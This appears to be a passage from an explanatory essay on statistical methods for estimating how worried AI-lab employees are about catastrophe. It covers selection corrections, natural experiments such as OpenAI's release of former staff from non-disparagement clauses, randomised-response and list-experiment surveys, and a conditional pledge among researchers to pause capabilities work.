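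The analyst first uses data on both the people who spoke and those who stayed silent to estimate each person's chance of speaking, then converts that chance into a correction term, λ. The analyst then estimates how much the speakers' worry rises with λ and subtracts the part of their worry that λ accounts for.

In an invented example, a company's former staff are alike except that a contract forbids half of them to criticise it. Among those free to speak, 20% do, and the speakers' worry averages 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among those under the restriction, only 5% speak, and their average is 8.1, because the restriction has kept all but the most worried quiet. Between the two groups, λ rises by about 0.66 and the speakers' average worry by 1.3, so each unit of λ adds about two points. If everyone spoke, λ would be 0 and the average would be 2.8 points below 6.8. The model therefore estimates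 that worry among all the former staff averages about 4, although nearly everyone who spoke was far above that.

The example depends on the contracts, which changed who spoke without changing what anyone believed. Without a variable z like that, people with the same traits all have the same λ. If engineers speak more often than salespeople and sound more worried, we can't tell from the data how much of the gap comes from beliefs and how much from selection. The model still produces an estimate, but only by assuming that worry about AI follows an exact bell curve, and there is no particular reason to think it does.

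Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, tested the model on 500 simulated people whose true values they knew. When the model included a variable that affected only selection (whether a person was observed), its estimates were roughly right. Five of the six true values fell within the margins of error and the sixth was just outside. But the margins were wide, and one effect with a true size of 1 was estimated at 0.73. Toomet and Henningsen warn that variables affecting only selection are hard to find in practice, because something that strongly affects whether people are observed tends to affect the outcome too.

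Even a perfect z can produce a bad estimate. The Norwegian survey gave randomly chosen people a better chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110, which brought in more respondents and couldn't have changed whether they had a job before the lockdown. Using that better chance as z, Heckman's model estimated that 83% had been employed, but the true figure was 57%. Bounds with no assumptions about the missing people ran from 30% to 83%. They included the true figure but were too wide to be much use, and the model's precise estimate was at their upper end.

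Dutz and colleagues think the model failed because some non-respondents saw the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others never saw it, and the two groups differed from the respondents in opposite directions. A method that used the timing of reminder emails to account for both groups produced an estimate closer to the truth.

Lab staff may be similarly mixed, since some fear catastrophe but are afraid to speak, while others have no view on it. If a company lifts its ban on criticism, more of the frightened people will speak. The model might then estimate that the most reluctant speakers are the most frightened, and assign a high level of fear to a salesperson who has never thought about extinction.

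### Events that free people to speak

The contracts OpenAI once gave to departing staff look like the best real candidate for z. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), they forbade former employees to criticise the company for life, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars.

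Piper's report caused an uproar. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them.

This is promising because it freed many people to speak, all on the same day and regardless of what they believed. A researcher could count how many former OpenAI staff warned of catastrophe in the months before and after, and compare those counts with the counts for former DeepMind staff over the same period. The researcher could also check whether the newly freed speakers were more or less worried than those who had spoken earlier.

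But a scandal about OpenAI prompted the release, which came just after Jan Leike publicly resigned. Former staff may have spoken up in June because they were free to, or because they had just become angrier or more worried. Comparing them with people who left DeepMind wouldn't separate these explanations, since the scandal wasn't about DeepMind.

Some of the people keenest to speak had also never accepted the restriction. The forum post *articles about recent openai departures* praised Daniel Kokotajlo for declining to sign extra confidentiality obligations when he left. The release couldn't free him, so its effects aren't evidence about people like him. It also didn't cover people with mutual agreements, who were probably fairly senior, and according to Samuel Marks, senior staff are the most worried. Confidentiality clauses may also have kept some people quiet after May.

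Vesting dates could also help correct the estimate, because employees' beliefs probably don't change in the week their stock vests, but they give up much less money by leaving after it does. In April 2025, OpenAI cut the wait before new hires' stock starts vesting from the usual 12 months to six, and in December it dropped the wait altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). People hired shortly before the April change therefore had a financial reason to stay for a year that people hired shortly after it didn't have. If the later hires left sooner, a researcher could ask the extra leavers what they believed.

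Stock vesting mostly affects who leaves, and most people who leave say nothing about catastrophe either way. An employee who has just received stock may fear losing its value by speaking. Money can also influence beliefs, since someone with $5 million in company stock has a reason to find reassuring arguments convincing. If it does, vesting can't be used to correct the estimate, because the correction needs a variable that affects whether people speak but not what they believe.

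Anthropic's share sale will provide a similar test. Insiders still had billions of shares they couldn't sell after the company went public in November 2026, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). When those restrictions end, leaving will become easier for many people at once. But that will include people who just want to retire, and because the date applies to nearly everyone, there will be few unaffected colleagues to compare those who leave with.

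New whistleblower laws make speaking out less risky without giving anyone money. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. Researchers could compare a company's Californian staff with its London staff before and after that date. But the law mainly covers people whose job is to manage such risks, and it protects reports to the authorities and to superiors, not posts on X. If the law works well, worried employees may have less need to go public. The effect of a new law is also hard to separate from everything else that changed in the same years, as the federal surveys showed.

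### Comparisons that need less modelling

A simpler method is to ask the same question of people who left a team and people who stayed. Members of a team did similar work and saw similar models, so a difference between the two groups is more likely to reflect who left. If the people who quit a safety team gave a median p(doom) of 15% and those who stayed gave 12%, leaving would have selected very little for worry, and other leavers' views would be a fair guide to the team's. If the figures were 40% and 5%, other leavers' views would not be a fair guide.

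People who stayed still work for the lab, however, and may not answer candidly. People who left may have changed their minds since, so asking them a year later wouldn't show what they believed at the time. Most teams are also small. Kokotajlo's group at OpenAI had about 30 people, enough to detect a very large difference between those who left and those who stayed, but not a modest one.

Public statements allow only a rough version of this comparison. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", in a post that Axios quoted. Coxon had spent most of his career at OpenAI and complained that many people there hadn't internalised the stakes. Coxon, who left, and Pachocki, who stayed, sound alike, but journalists noticed both because they sounded alarmed.

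Comparing a person's statements before and after leaving can show how much the job restrained what they said. Coxon's name is on akrolsmir's July copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" signatory list, so while he was still at Anthropic he publicly endorsed the view that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's control. Six weeks later he wrote that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The second statement is much stronger, but he didn't choose the wording of the first, which its organisers had kept mild to attract signatures. People may also become more extreme after quitting because they want to feel that they did the right thing. Private notes written before the decision would be better evidence, if the person were willing to share them.

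People who left without a grievance are probably the most useful group for correcting the estimate. In the worked example, 10% of the unworried staff and 15% of the worried staff left in a year. Suppose that 10% of each group left for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or a move to another city, and that the extra 5% of worried staff left because of their fears. Then 20 worried and 80 unworried people left for ordinary reasons, so 20% of these leavers were worried, the same share as in the whole company.

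Hardly any former employees will volunteer their beliefs, so someone would have to ask them. A random sample of 200 from the roughly 1,500 people who leave the three main labs each year would estimate the share who hold a given belief to within about seven percentage points, if they all replied. People who have left no longer depend on the lab, though they may still own its stock.

John Schulman's case shows why it is worth asking former staff who made no public complaint. He said that a lack of support for alignment research wasn't why he left OpenAI in 2024, so a list of public complaints would leave him out. But he signed the July 2026 letter, commenting that it would help establish shared knowledge that the labs might need to coordinate as AI research speeds up.

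The method fails if ordinary reasons for leaving aren't independent of worry. Worried people may turn down a rival's money more often because they think their work matters, and a sample of people who left for money would then be less worried than insiders as a whole. People also misreport why they left, as the exit interviews showed, and many have more than one reason.

### Questions that hide each person's answer

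If staff are afraid to answer a survey honestly, randomised response can let them answer without revealing their own view. Each person privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question such as "Is your p(doom) above 10%?" Anyone who rolls a one says yes and anyone who rolls a six says no, whatever they believe. Everyone else tells the truth.

Suppose 1,200 employees do this and 360 say yes. About 200 of them will have rolled a one, so 160 of the yes answers are honest. About 800 people rolled a number from two to five, which means that 160 out of 800, or 20%, are worried. In symbols, with w for the worried share,

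share saying yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × w

The disguise raises the estimate's margin of error to about four points, compared with about two if the same 1,200 people had answered directly and honestly.

The method relies on people following the instructions, and some don't like saying yes to an alarming question just because of a die roll. If a quarter of those who rolled a one said no anyway, the estimate would fall from 20% to 14%. The method also protects people only partly. In this example, a person who says yes has a 56% chance of being worried, compared with 20% for a random colleague, so a manager with a list of names and answers would still learn something. In a small team, the manager could learn a great deal. If nobody in a team of five were worried, the chance of all five saying yes would be about one in 7,800.

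A list experiment estimates how many staff are worried without asking anyone to say so directly. A random half of the staff see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I have worked here for over a year", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "My p(doom) is above 10%". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, the difference of 0.2 means that about 20% of staff have a p(doom) above 10%.

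Nobody reveals which statements apply to them unless they answer none or all five, but the estimate is much noisier. With 600 people in each half, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 31%, and a team of 20 would be far too small for a useful estimate. Mentioning catastrophe may also make people treat the rest of the list differently.

Both methods deal with dishonest answers, but neither helps with people who delete the invitation.

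### An outside survey of a random sample

To reduce nonresponse, an outside body such as a university could draw 500 names at random from a lab's full staff list and work hard to reach all of them. If 400 answered and a quarter of those were worried, the share of the 500 who were worried would be between 20% and 40%, though sampling error would widen that range for the whole staff. Anthropic's poll got more than three times as many answers, but its bounds are about 75 points apart because about three-quarters of the staff didn't reply.

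A higher response rate helps only if the extra respondents resemble the people still missing. In Norway, the survey overstated average earnings before the lockdown by 18% among people offered no reward and by 30% among those offered the best odds of winning, even though more people in the latter group took part. Dutz and colleagues suggest randomly assigning different rewards so that researchers can at least detect the problem. If the groups then answer differently, the results must depend on who responds. At a lab where many employees are millionaires, it may be hard to find a reward that affects whether they respond.

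The company would also have to hand over a complete staff list, including contractors if the survey covers them. The surveyor would have to use the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline at every lab, or the answers wouldn't be comparable.

Anonymity is hard to deliver. Publishing that 100% of a four-person team is worried exposes all four. Leaving out small teams doesn't always help, because if a company publishes one figure for a whole department and another for everyone except one team, a reader can work out the missing team's result by subtraction. A combination of job, office and year of joining may also identify a person. It makes sense to publish results only for large groups and to keep individual answers from the employer. This can't work for executives, though, because each lab has only a few dozen, and their colleagues could probably recognise most of them from their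 answers.

### A pledge that depends on other people

The 2026 proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* deals with the fear of acting alone. A researcher would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for some number of months, but only if enough people at each of the leading labs made the same promise. The proposal initially listed seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. People who pledged could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

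The organisers would first survey staff to find out whether any version of the pledge was acceptable and what put people off. If there was enough interest, they would set up a website where researchers pledged under their real names. The site would keep the names secret unless the number of pledges reached a threshold, but would show a running total for each lab under a label such as "Org. A" or "Org. B". The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to stop work towards mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

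The total would have an advantage over a letter as a measure of belief, because people who pledge might lose their pay, job or visa. Foreign staff on some American visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their job. Someone who pledges despite these risks probably takes the danger seriously. Colleagues also couldn't see who hadn't signed a secret pledge, which removes some of the pressure that made OpenAI's 2023 letter so hard to interpret.

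A low total would be much less informative. Maya wouldn't sign, because she expects rivals to ignore a slowdown, and a frightened colleague with a mortgage might not either. Failure may show, as suggested in the proposal, that researchers are reluctant to act and so the industry can't regulate itself, but that reluctance isn't evidence that they think the danger is small. A high total could mislead too. If the threshold looked unreachable, people might sign just to make a point, without expecting to have to follow through.

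The preliminary survey could reveal more about beliefs than the pledge itself. Its organizers could ask a random half of respondents whether they would sign the pledge if 50 colleagues per lab joined them, and the other half whether they would sign if 500 did. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the fear of being one of a few keeps people quiet. Adding a question about p(doom) would show how many worried people wouldn't sign on any terms.

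The proposal does not yet include a way for people to prove they work at a lab without their employer finding out, and its author doubts that there is a risk-free way to verify a work email address. The running totals could also reveal who signed. Regular visitors could probably guess which lab was "Org. A" from its size, and if its total went from zero to one the day after a heated meeting about safety, everyone who attended would have a good idea who had signed.
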